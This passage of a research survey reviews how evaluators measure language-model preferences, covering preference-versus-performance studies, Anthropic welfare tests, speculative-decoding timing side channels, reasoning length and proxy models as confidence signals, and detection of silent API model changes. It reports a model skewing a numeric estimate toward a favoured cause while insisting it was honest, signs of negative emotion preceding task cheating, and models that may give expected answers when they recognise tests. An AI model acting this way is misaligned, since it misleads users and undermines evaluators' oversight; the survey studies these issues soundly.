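A similar gap appears in games with a partner. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) inferred how much weight models gave to their partner's payoff and to the environment, first from standard one-off questions and then from the games. Both weights were higher when inferred from the questions.

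The size of such gaps depends on which answers the evaluator allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 fictional dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 when it had to pick a side in both parts. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" and "depends", probably because the cases where the model still picked a side reflected stronger preferences.

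Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to zero or below for many models. Much of that drop comes from the method, because Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers, and some models gave so few others that their rankings were based on little data. The same model can therefore seem consistent or inconsistent depending on the options in the prompt.

### Preferences and performance

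A model might also act on its preferences without being asked to choose. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 entities that a user might donate to. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities a user should support. The preference ratings correlated with the advice ratings at 0.94 to 0.98.

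That result is limited evidence, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" are nearly the same question. Refusals are more informative, because all five models took more attempts to give a usable answer when the question involved entities they ranked low. The researchers repeated each request up to 100 times until they got such an answer, and the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.83.

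The link nearly disappeared when the models had to perform a task. Slama and colleagues told the models that answering a reading question correctly would win money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. In one of the two more accurate for preferred entities, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that involved using tools, but had too few runs to rule out a small one.

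Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a larger test of the same idea. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. All 28 fits predicted unseen choices with 88.9% to 100% accuracy. Some of the rankings would be alarming if models acted on them. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

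The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote two versions of a piece, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two versions without seeing the promises, and a majority vote decided which was better. The experiment covered 8,400 pairs.

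The researchers used the same judging method to test other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version, leaving out ties:

| Versions compared | Essays | Grant summaries | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well or not | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
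| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the main result, 48.7% to 53.6%, rules out an average advantage of more than about 4 points for preferred outcomes. Urging the models to do well gave an advantage of nearly 27 points, so they evidently weren't already writing as well as they could. Neither a wider gap in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays produced an effect.

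The evidence for any single model is weaker. Each combination of model and task had 300 pairs, so after correction for 28 tests, the confidence interval extends about 9 points in each direction, or more with ties removed. A model could favor its preferred outcomes by 5 points without the test detecting it. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the newest frontier models because of their cost.

The null result does little to explain why the promises failed. The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as part of the scenario rather than a real chance to save lives. But a promise can affect writing quality, since the models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman treat this as a response to a cue, because they picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid rather than using each model's own ranking. Still, a model would presumably rank those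 causes very low, so a strong dislike of an outcome may affect performance even if a mild preference doesn't.

Other evidence suggests that models do act on preferences when they have an easy way to do so. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked various leisure activities and, in separate conversations, asked them to choose at random between two of the activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had rated higher, even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly.

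In another test, models were asked to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. They were told that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted toward the good cause. In one run, the good cause would receive the donation only if the estimate was no more than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised this down to 36 million while insisting that it was being honest.

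A model can directly change a number or a choice, but in Zhou and Ackerman's test it had to write something better, perhaps without any hint in the prompt about how to do so. This may explain much of the difference, but not all of it. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient.

### Anthropic's tests of task preferences

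Anthropic publishes tests of Claude's preferences in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences*, a post that adapts the method from the Claude 4 card, explains that Anthropic had the model choose between pairs of tasks and turned the results into Elo ratings. Doing no task was rated zero, so a negative rating would mean that the model usually preferred to opt out. Most forced choices can't show this, because the model has to pick one of the options even if it would choose neither when allowed to.

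In April 2026, Anthropic included task preferences in the welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, alongside interviews with the model and measurements of its internal activity. According to *Task Preferences*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, the test used pairs drawn from 3,600 artificial tasks. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the best predictors of choices in all the models tested. Mythos Preview's choices correlated with difficulty more strongly than any other model's, and it was the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that let it explore and act on its own.

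Wang and colleagues, who had no access to Claude's internals, found something similar using different tasks and models from many companies. A question that let the model be very helpful had a 76% chance of being preferred to one that didn't, and a question with a high risk of harm had only a 33% chance of being preferred to one with a low risk. This similarity makes it less likely that those two preferences depend on how Anthropic wrote its tasks.

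Outsiders can't repeat the rest of Anthropic's assessment because itAPI doesn't return Claude's logprobs or internal activity, both of which the company can read. *Model Welfare*, another summary of the card, describes classifiers that detect representations of emotions in that activity. The classifiers' readings correlated with the preferences the model expressed, and signs of negative emotion preceded cases in which the model cheated on a task. These findings connect an internal state to behavior, which a list of choices can't do, but a correlation doesn't show that the state caused the cheating.

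*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found few surprises about welfare in the newest card, which covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Claude Opus 5*, also by Mowshowitz, raised a more general problem with this kind of evidence. The assessment of Opus 5 relied on metrics and answers to test questions, and the model seemed better than earlier ones at giving the right answers to tests.

### Why choices and conduct might differ

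A consistent ranking that has no effect on performance could be an artefact of the prompt, since a utility model can closely fit choices that reflect no values. The results of Mahajan and colleagues support this reading, as do the changes that Yamin and colleagues caused by adding a probability. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the models Slama and colleagues tested gave similar rankings whether they compared pairs or ranked a list, and those rankings predicted refusals in separate conversations. An artefact of one question format should not carry over so well to another format and to other conversations.

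The preference could also be real but have no influence on effort. A model might learn from its training data that people speak more warmly of one charity than another, and reproduce this when it ranks charities or gives advice. That association wouldn't make it read a passage more carefully. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect such associations.

They also suggest that training may suppress the effect of preferences. Developers train models to be helpful in every task, and this training could outweigh any preference about who benefits. This possibility is more worrying for safety than a weak association, because the effect could reappear in unusual situations or in a model with less of that training.

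Researchers could distinguish between these last two explanations by running Zhou and Ackerman's experiment on versions of one model from before, during and after its training in helpfulness. Promised outcomes should affect the early versions more if training suppresses the preference, but should make little difference at any stage if the preference never influenced effort. Early versions are worse at following instructions, so the comparison would also need the test in which the researchers urged the model to do well. Only developers can run this comparison on closed models.

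Researchers could also alter the preference inside a model. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained classifiers on the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B to predict which tasks the models would choose. They found a pattern that followed the models' preferences as they changed with the situation. This matters because, as *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out, if a model happens to choose maths problems, a classifier might only detect that a task is a maths problem. Such a classifier should fail when a new context makes the model avoid maths.

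The researchers also altered Gemma's activity along the pattern. A follow-up experiment could strengthen the pattern for debugging while the model debugs code. If the model then chose debugging more often but wrote code of the same quality, the preference would be real but wouldn't drive effort.

All of these experiments are harder to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Stated values, revealed habits*, a forum post on measuring AI behavior, warns that such a model may give the expected answers only during the evaluation. Wang and colleagues consider this less of a threat to their study, because it isn't obvious whether sorting words or writing crossword clues is the "right" choice. An experiment that promises to save 1,000 lives is much easier to recognize as a test.

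Logprobs would help most in checking whether a preference is an artefact of the prompt. If a model answers immediately, an evaluator could read its choice probabilities for 50 wordings, each with the options in both orders, using 100 queries. They could also read the probability that the model refuses, instead of repeating a request up to 100 times as Slama and colleagues did.

Logprobs for whole texts might show whether a preference affects effort, though logprobs for the letters "A" and "B" wouldn't. An evaluator could take a good essay and a poor one, and compute the probability of each after a prompt that promises a high-ranked outcome and again after one that promises a low-ranked outcome. If the high-ranked promise raised the good essay's probability relative to the poor one's, that would show an influence, even one too small for judges to notice. The evaluator would need a model that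 gives probabilities for supplied text, which usually means one with open weights. They would also still have to test whether the shift was large enough to change the essays the model writes.

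## Can response time, answer length or a second model stand in for a probability?

People usually take longer to choose between two options they like about equally. If language models did too, an evaluator could estimate how close a choice was by timing a single reply or counting the reasoning tokens before the answer. The evaluator could also use a second model, one that still shows its token probabilities, to estimate the ones the first model hides. Response time is nearly useless for measuring preferences. Reasoning length and second models do provide information, but most of the evidence concerns whether an answer is right, not how strongly a model prefers it.

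### What makes a reply slow

A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, however easy the token is to predict. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) points out that the token after "1 + 2 =" is easier to predict than the one after "log(53.5) =", but a standard model spends about the same computation on each. It therefore takes about as long to write "A" with a probability of 0.51 as with 0.99.

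How long a reply takes depends mainly on its length. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that response time was almost proportional to the number of tokens, and that switching reasoning on could make a model more than ten times slower. Network delays and server load add noise. The token count, when the API reports it, is therefore a better measure of how long a model reasoned than response time.

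Timing could add information only if the model takes longer on some tokens than on others. It does, because companies speed up the easy parts of a reply with shortcuts, the best known of which is speculative decoding.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Checking several tokens takes the large model about as long as writing one, so accepted drafts speed up the reply. According to Carlini and Nasr, the method can double a model's speed.

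*The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) gives the rule for accepting a drafted token. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for token x and q(x) the small model's. The large model always accepts the token if p(x) is at least q(x), and otherwise accepts it with probability p(x) / q(x). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which it gives more probability than the small model does. The output then has exactly the same distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

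Averaging over the tokens the small model might draft gives the expected acceptance rate:

Σₓ q(x) × min(1, p(x) / q(x)) = Σₓ min(p(x), q(x))

The sum on the right is the overlap of the two distributions, or 1 minus the total variation distance between them.

Suppose the large model would choose debugging with probability 0.9 and a poem with probability 0.1, while the small model would choose them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The small model drafts debugging 60% of the time, and the large model always accepts that draft. The small model drafts the poem 40% of the time, and the large model accepts a quarter of those drafts. The overall acceptance rate is therefore 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The large model replaces the rejected 30% with debugging, which brings debugging's total to the required 0.9.

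Now suppose both models choose debugging with probability 0.6. The overlap is 1, so the large model accepts every drafted token. If the small model drafts three tokens at a time and the overlap is the same at each position, the large model produces four tokens per check, compared with about 2.5 in the first case. The reply is faster even though the large model's preference is much weaker, because the speed depends on how well the two models agree.

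Even an evaluator who knew the small model's probabilities would have trouble inferring the large model's from the acceptance rate. A rate of 0.7 also fits a large model that chooses the poem with probability 0.7, since 0.3 + 0.4 is 0.7. Measuring the rate would take many runs, and the evaluator could instead count the letters those runs produce. After 100 runs, the standard error would be 4.6 percentage points for the acceptance rate and 3.0 for the share of runs that chose debugging. If the reply is a single letter, its timing doesn't show whether the small model's choice was accepted, because the large model produces any replacement during the same check. Acceptance can only make later tokens arrive sooner.

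Many systems use simpler rules. With greedy decoding, the large model accepts a drafted token only if it is the token the large model ranks highest. A large model with a probability of 0.51 for debugging would accept the same draft as one with 0.99. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) shows that acceptance in such systems depends on how the large model ranks the tokens and on the margin between them. When the margin is wide, the small model's distribution can differ more from the large model's before a draft is rejected, so the large model's certainty can have some effect on speed.

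The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. *PARD-2* (2026) trained a small model to match Llama 3.1 8B and found that acceptance rates correlated strongly with the larger model's confidence. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) paired a model of 1 billion parameters with one of 7 billion and compared four kinds of prompt. The large model accepted drafts most often in casual chat (56.5%), where it was also the least certain (average entropy 1.25). For code, the average entropy was 0.89 and the acceptance rate was 53.8%. These are averages, so certainty could still predict acceptance within each kind of prompt. But an evaluator who inferred certainty from speed would have wrongly concluded that the model was more certain in chat than in code.

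### What timing revealed in 2024

Security researchers studied these differences in speed because the timing could expose private conversations, even when the traffic was encrypted. Carlini and Nasr identified the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with more than 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between particular messages or infer the user's language. They reported the problem to OpenAI in January 2024 and to Anthropic in April.

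In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. They used the pattern of accepted and rejected drafts, which affects the size of the data packets a service sends. Across four versions of speculative decoding, they succeeded 77.6% to 100% of the time at a temperature of 0.3, and 24% to 99.6% at a temperature of 1. Guessing would succeed 2% of the time.

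In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) came closer to detecting a model's choice. They had models label pieces of text and explain each label. Some labels tended to come with longer explanations, so they could infer the label from the response time. With GPT-4o, they were correct about 75% of the time. But an evaluator can already see the label, and this method doesn't reveal how probable it was.

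All three studies identified what a user or model had written by comparing it with recorded examples, which doesn't require knowing any token's probability. None was designed to measure a preference.

Companies can also remove the signal an evaluator relies on by adding protections for their users. Wei and colleagues found that sending tokens in groups cut the accuracy of their method by up to 50%, and adding random padding to each packet cut it by 70%. Padding every packet to the same size cut it by 98%, but made the content of each packet 230 times as large.

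### Longer reasoning over close choices

The length of a model's reasoning is a more promising measure, because the model determines when to stop. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) tested whether models reason for longer when a choice is close. In the study, 1,854 people and six reasoning models chose which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a policy on hate speech. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Some pairs of posts contained equally offensive language, and in others one post was clearly worse.

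When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to choose. The models' reasoning was also longer, with increases ranging from 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% for the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning mentioned secondary details, such as replies and the number of likes, more often in these cases. This is consistent with a model deciding easy cases by the most obvious difference and looking for other differences when that one is missing.

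The choice was about a policy, not about what the model would rather do, but like a preference question, it had no answer that anyone can check. Davidson also varied the difficulty deliberately, so the result is stronger evidence than a correlation between long reasoning and choices that happened to be hard.

For a single choice, however, a model's reasoning length correlated weakly with people's response time, at 0.15 to 0.19. The correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson grouped the pairs into 28 combinations of language and compared the averages. Each combination contained nearly 1,000 pairs on average. The correlation for single choices is weak partly because people's response times vary for many reasons.

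An evaluator would instead need to compare reasoning length with how often the model makes the same choice when asked again. Researchers could do this on an open model by giving it each pair of options 100 times and checking whether the pairs with the longest reasoning also had the most evenly split choices.

Reasoning length is likely to be an imperfect guide to the probability of a choice, because it describes only one of the chains a model could have written. If the first few words always settled the choice, a model that picked debugging in 70% of its chains and the poem in 30% could keep all of them short. Its reasoning could then be as short as that of a model that almost always picks debugging. Length also can't show which option is more likely, so the evaluator would still need the answer.

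### Length as a sign of a wrong answer

Most studies of reasoning length test whether it can identify mistakes. Devic and colleagues reported in 2025 that shorter reasoning was a useful sign of a right answer. According to Althoubi's summary of their results, length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models. Devic and colleagues concluded that training a model to reason changes the relationship between length and correctness.

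Althoubi's comparison of models with reasoning on and off supports a different explanation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. The highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link, and recorded the prediction as failed.

The format of the question mattered much more. On the three sets of maths problems with open answers, the AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965, with the highest figure on problems from the AMC, an American maths competition. On the two multiple-choice tests, it ranged from 0.521 to 0.798, and all of Devic and colleagues' figures fall within that range. Hard maths problems can take many times as many tokens as easy ones, so their answers can vary in length more than answers to multiple-choice questions usually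 do.

Answer length also transferred worst of the measures between tests. In all eight models (counting a model with reasoning on and off as two), its AUROC was lower on the other four tests than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220. Good results with length on one set of questions are therefore little reason to trust it on another. Forced choices between tasks have more in common with the multiple-choice tests, where length did poorly, than with MATH-500.

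Counting certain words in a model's reasoning can help predict errors just because the count reflects length, since longer texts contain more of these words. Althoubi counted expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" and "wait", in the reasoning of Qwen3-8B. The count predicted errors on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, after Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could explain.

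*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) compared reasoning length with measures that take more computation. It tested three open reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, covering maths, science and trivia. Wrong answers followed longer reasoning in every set, with median lengths between 1.33 and 4.79 times those for right answers. Length alone had an average AUROC of 0.686. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten sampled answers and their probabilities, scored 0.678, and the average entropy of the model's token probabilities scored 0.673.

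The researchers then sorted the replies into ten groups by length and calculated the AUROC within each group. The AUROC for length fell to 0.524, which was almost inevitable because replies in the same group had similar lengths. But the AUROCs for semantic entropy and average token entropy each fell by less than 0.02. Both could still be used to find errors among replies of similar length, so counting tokens can't fully replace either of them.

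### Does doubt make the reasoning longer?

A long chain of reasoning could be a result of uncertainty or merely occur alongside it. Braun, Loose and colleagues first showed that the length can change without the answer changing. They asked Gemma 4 31B 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and recorded its answers with no reasoning. They then filled the space for reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting (1, 2, 3 and so on). At every length they tested, the original answer remained the model's most likely reply.

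An evaluator who used length as a measure of doubt would conclude that the model had become much less sure that snow is white. The padding also distorted measures based on logprobs. Totals over the whole text rose with every added number, while averages moved toward the value for the very predictable counting sequence. Logprobs for the reasoning would therefore not solve the problem unless the evaluator could separate relevant text from filler.

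But the researchers wrote the filler themselves, so although the test shows that extra tokens needn't indicate doubt, it doesn't explain why a model produces a long chain of its own. In November 2026, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues addressed that question directly with an experiment in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*.

Cheng and colleagues studied three open models with 32 billion parameters. They stopped each model whenever it proposed an answer in its reasoning and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between high and low ratings. They could add this difference to the model's activity to make it act more confident, or subtract it to make it act less confident.

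Adding confidence after a proposed answer shortened the rest of the reply by an average of 1,323 tokens, and the models proposed about four fewer answers. Subtracting confidence lengthened the rest of the reply by an average of 2,511 tokens, and the models proposed nearly five more answers. Accuracy changed little in either case. When the researchers added a small amount of confidence from the start, replies became 8.4% to 20.0% shorter, but average accuracy dropped by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

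This is good evidence that a model's internal confidence can affect how long it reasons, but weaker evidence that an evaluator can infer confidence from length, because other things also affect length. In two of the models, the strength of the unaltered confidence pattern correlated with whether the model stopped at a proposed answer (0.49 and 0.64). The third model showed no such correlation, although altering the pattern still changed the length. The models also sometimes gave up, ending with a remark about how much time they had spent and no sign of confidence.

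About 87% of the replies contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed five to nine times on average before stopping. If models behave the same way when choosing between debugging and writing a poem, long reasoning might mean that a model is rechecking a choice it never came close to changing. Developers can also change reasoning length through the reasoning-effort setting or by training a new version to be briefer, so an evaluator should compare lengths only within one model at one setting.

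### Probabilities from another model

An evaluator can also give the same prompt to an open model and use its probabilities as estimates of the closed model's. Shrivastava and colleagues tried this in 2023 to estimate how confident a closed model was. The method needs only one query to the open model and no training data.

How well a second model's probabilities can stand in for the closed model's depends on how similar the two models are. One way to measure that similarity is the overlap that determines the speed of speculative decoding. If the closed model chooses debugging with probability 0.9 and the open one with probability 0.6, the estimate is 30 points too low, and the error can't be detected from the open model's output. In the study of four kinds of prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted only about 54% of the smaller model's drafts, so a small model's probabilities can differ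 substantially from a larger one's.

The experiments with professional tasks showed that preferences also differ between models. An evaluator can use a second model to estimate which tasks a closed model is likely to favour, but this would miss the closed model's unusual preferences, which are often what the evaluator most wants to know.

Training the second model on the first one's text can bring their probabilities closer together. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) used this approach to predict when an AI agent's code would fail to run. In a reversal of speculative decoding, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, reads text the large model has already written and calculates a probability for each token.

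For each token, the small model gives the logprob, the gap between it and the logprob of the model's most likely token, and the entropy of the model's distribution. Grotov and Malykh summarized these numbers over the agent's three most recent steps, keeping its reasoning separate from its actions, such as running code. They then trained a simple classifier to estimate from the summary the probability that the next piece of code would run without an error.

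They trained both the small model and the classifier on recorded work by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, including whether each piece of code had run. This table shows how well several methods predicted failures on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems that was not part of the training data:

| Method | Whose token probabilities it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | None | 0.57 |
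| Classifier with the untrained small model | Small model's | 0.61 |
| Average logprob of the agent's whole text | Agent's | 0.65 |
| Average logprob of the agent's last block of text | Agent's | 0.68 |
| Classifier with the trained small model | Small model's | 0.77 |
| Classifier with the agent's logprobs | Agent's | 0.82 |

The trained small model did better than a plain average of the agent's own logprobs. This doesn't show that its probabilities were better, because the classifier was also trained on examples of failure, which the average didn't use. A classifier that could use the agent's own logprobs did better still.

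The method worked less well on a closed model. The small model trained on Qwen3-Coder's text judged code by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an AUROC of 0.69, up from 0.60 before training. Training it on Claude's text might help, but that would be a form of distillation, which companies are trying to prevent.

Grotov and Malykh also used the score to block code that looked likely to fail and have the agent try again. On SWE-Bench Verified, the share of code that failed to run fell from 21% to 15%, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens. But the share of problems it solved also fell, from 49% to 44%, partly because the system blocked some code that would have worked.

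A small model could predict an agent's failures without recovering the agent's probabilities. Strange-looking code may be more likely to fail whether or not the agent gave it a high probability, and a small model can detect the strangeness. In a choice between debugging and writing a poem, neither answer is strange and neither can fail, so these results give little idea of how well the method would measure a preference. Researchers could test this by comparing the small model's probabilities for "A" and "B" with those of a large open model.

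### Estimators trained on a closed model's answers

A trained estimator doesn't have to be a language model. Most organizations test a model on questions with known answers before using it. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) use those test results to estimate how likely the model is to be right about a new question.

Their method finds the past questions most similar to the new one and checks how often the model got them right. If the model answered eight of the ten nearest questions correctly, that suggests a probability of around 0.8 that its new answer is correct. A classifier combines this record with the similarity of the questions and any other measures, such as stated confidence or the agreement between repeated answers. The method needs only one reply to the new question if the evaluator uses only measures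 that need a single reply.

Mbacke and colleagues report that their classifiers consistently did better than existing measures on several models and question sets, and gave well-calibrated estimates. No one type of classifier was best for every task, so an evaluator would have to compare several. The method also needs enough marked answers to train the classifier and a separate set to search for similar questions.

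*Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network that estimates whether a question falls within a closed model's knowledge. The network normally receives the question, the model's answer and the answer's token probability, p. It is trained to output p if the answer is right and 1 − p if it is wrong. The target for a wrong answer with a token probability of 0.95 is therefore 0.05, while the target for an answer with a token probability of 0.55 is 0.55 if right and 0.45 if wrong. Sheng and colleagues interpret this middle range as partial knowledge.

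They also built a version for models that hide their token probabilities. It performed almost as well as the original and better than the methods they compared it with. The network is small enough to train on a consumer graphics card. But its training target differs by design from the token probability whenever the language model is wrong, so it estimates reliability, not the hidden probability. It also can't be applied directly to preferences, because the target requires a right answer.

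Mbacke and colleagues' approach is easier to adapt. An evaluator could replace "right or wrong" with "chose the first task or the second" and train an estimator to predict a closed model's choices from descriptions of the tasks. Their training penalty, like ConfTuner's, is lowest on average when the estimate equals the true probability. If the model chooses debugging in 64% of many similar pairs, predicting 0.64 gives the lowest average penalty, even if each pair appears only once. The estimator could therefore learn choice probabilities without any repeated prompts. At 300 output tokens per run, running 5,000 different pairs once on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $66, while running each pair 100 times would cost about $6,600.

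The saving comes from assuming that pairs which look similar to the estimator have similar choice probabilities. If the model always chooses debugging in half of the pairs and never in the other half, an estimator that can't distinguish the halves will predict 0.50 for every pair. An evaluator could detect this by running a few dozen pairs 100 times each and comparing the frequencies with the predictions. The evaluator would need to repeat this check, and probably collect new choices, whenever the company updated the model.

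## What can evaluators no longer do when token probabilities are withheld?

Evaluators of closed models can no longer get the probability a model assigns to text they wrote themselves. This is the only ability they have lost completely. They can still detect changes to a model, look for benchmark questions in its training data and forecast rare harmful outputs, but the methods now cost more or work on fewer models. Token probabilities would have been less useful for some of this work anyway when a model reasons before it answers.

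### Detecting silent changes

A preference study can take weeks, and its results make sense only if the model stays the same throughout. Companies can change a model without changing its name, for example by training it further or storing its weights less precisely to save money. Suppose an update raises the probability of choosing debugging over a poem from 0.64 to 0.70. An evaluator who counts the model's answer letters would need about 960 runs before the update and 960 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing the change.

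Chauvin and colleagues designed a much cheaper test, called logprob tracking. The evaluator sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the top-k logprobs. After ten readings from each of two periods, the evaluator averages each token's logprob within each period and compares the averages:

S = (1/m) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

aᵢ and bᵢ are the average logprobs of token i in the two periods, and m is the number of tokens. If a token is missing from a reading, the evaluator gives it the lowest logprob in that reading. To check whether S could be due to chance, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the 20 readings into two random groups of ten and counts how often the groups differ by at least S. One letter is enough because further training usually alters nearly all of a model's weights, which shifts its probabilities even for unrelated prompts.

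The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them further, deleting weights or adding noise. In this test, AUROC is the chance that an altered version differs more from the original than the original differs from itself.

| Test | What the evaluator compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU subset | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
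| Model equality testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume one round of queries an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Since each test compares ten rounds with another ten, a change would take about ten hours to show up fully. Running all ten rounds of logprob tracking every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also ran logprob tracking every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints from ten providers. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's and flagged only differences far outside an endpoint's normal range. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints appeared to change. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so most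 of the 37 remain unconfirmed. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, uses no logprobs. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. For example, if an update raises one of two tied logits by 0.1, that token's probability rises from 0.50 to only 0.52 at a temperature of 1, but to more than 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.01.

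To find such prompts, the evaluator sends many random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. Rounding and small fluctuations between requests make ties common, though exact ties should almost never happen. The researchers found at least one such prompt on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. They then collected 50 answers to each of five prompts as a reference. At each check, they compared three new answers per prompt with this reference.

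This method reached an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for a complete test every hour. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. Logprob tracking still did slightly better, but where the new method works, an evaluator loses very little by not having logprobs. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the new method flagged eight changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its changelog that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different, larger one.

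The method needs a low temperature and a visible first token. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. It would also fail on Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, because evaluators can't see their reasoning or set their temperature.

Evaluators can still tell when a hidden-reasoning model has been swapped for another model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer pays for. They asked models to pick from short lists of numbers, letters, colors and the like. Models differ in which answers they pick most often, so the share of runs that produce each answer works as a fingerprint. The researchers collected 1,000 answers to each of five prompts from a trusted source, then compared them with 50 answers per prompt from the service under test.

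The tests covered 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. In the four cases Miao and colleagues examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each check cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) used a similar method on 165 models. With about 120 one-token answers per check, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions were both 10.6% at one threshold.

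A small update to the same model is much harder to detect from text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four open models from text written by versions of those models with less precise weights. The classifiers were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing. Evaluators might detect such a change by repeatedly asking benchmark questions, but asking Claude Fable 5.2 100 questions an hour would cost about $11,600 a year, even if each answer used only 300 output tokens.

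### Scoring supplied text

An evaluator with logprobs for supplied text can measure the probability a model assigns to any sentence, including one it would never write. Most closed APIs stopped providing these logprobs before they hid the ones for their models' own output. OpenAI's older completion models could return logprobs for the user's text, but its chat models return them only for the text they generate.

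Linguists relied on this kind of scoring to compare minimal pairs, near-identical sentences like those Song and colleagues used. One standard test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs. Many benchmarks also check whether the right answer is more probable than fixed wrong ones. Katz (2026) notes in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that a widely used testing program scores hundreds of benchmarks by likelihood.

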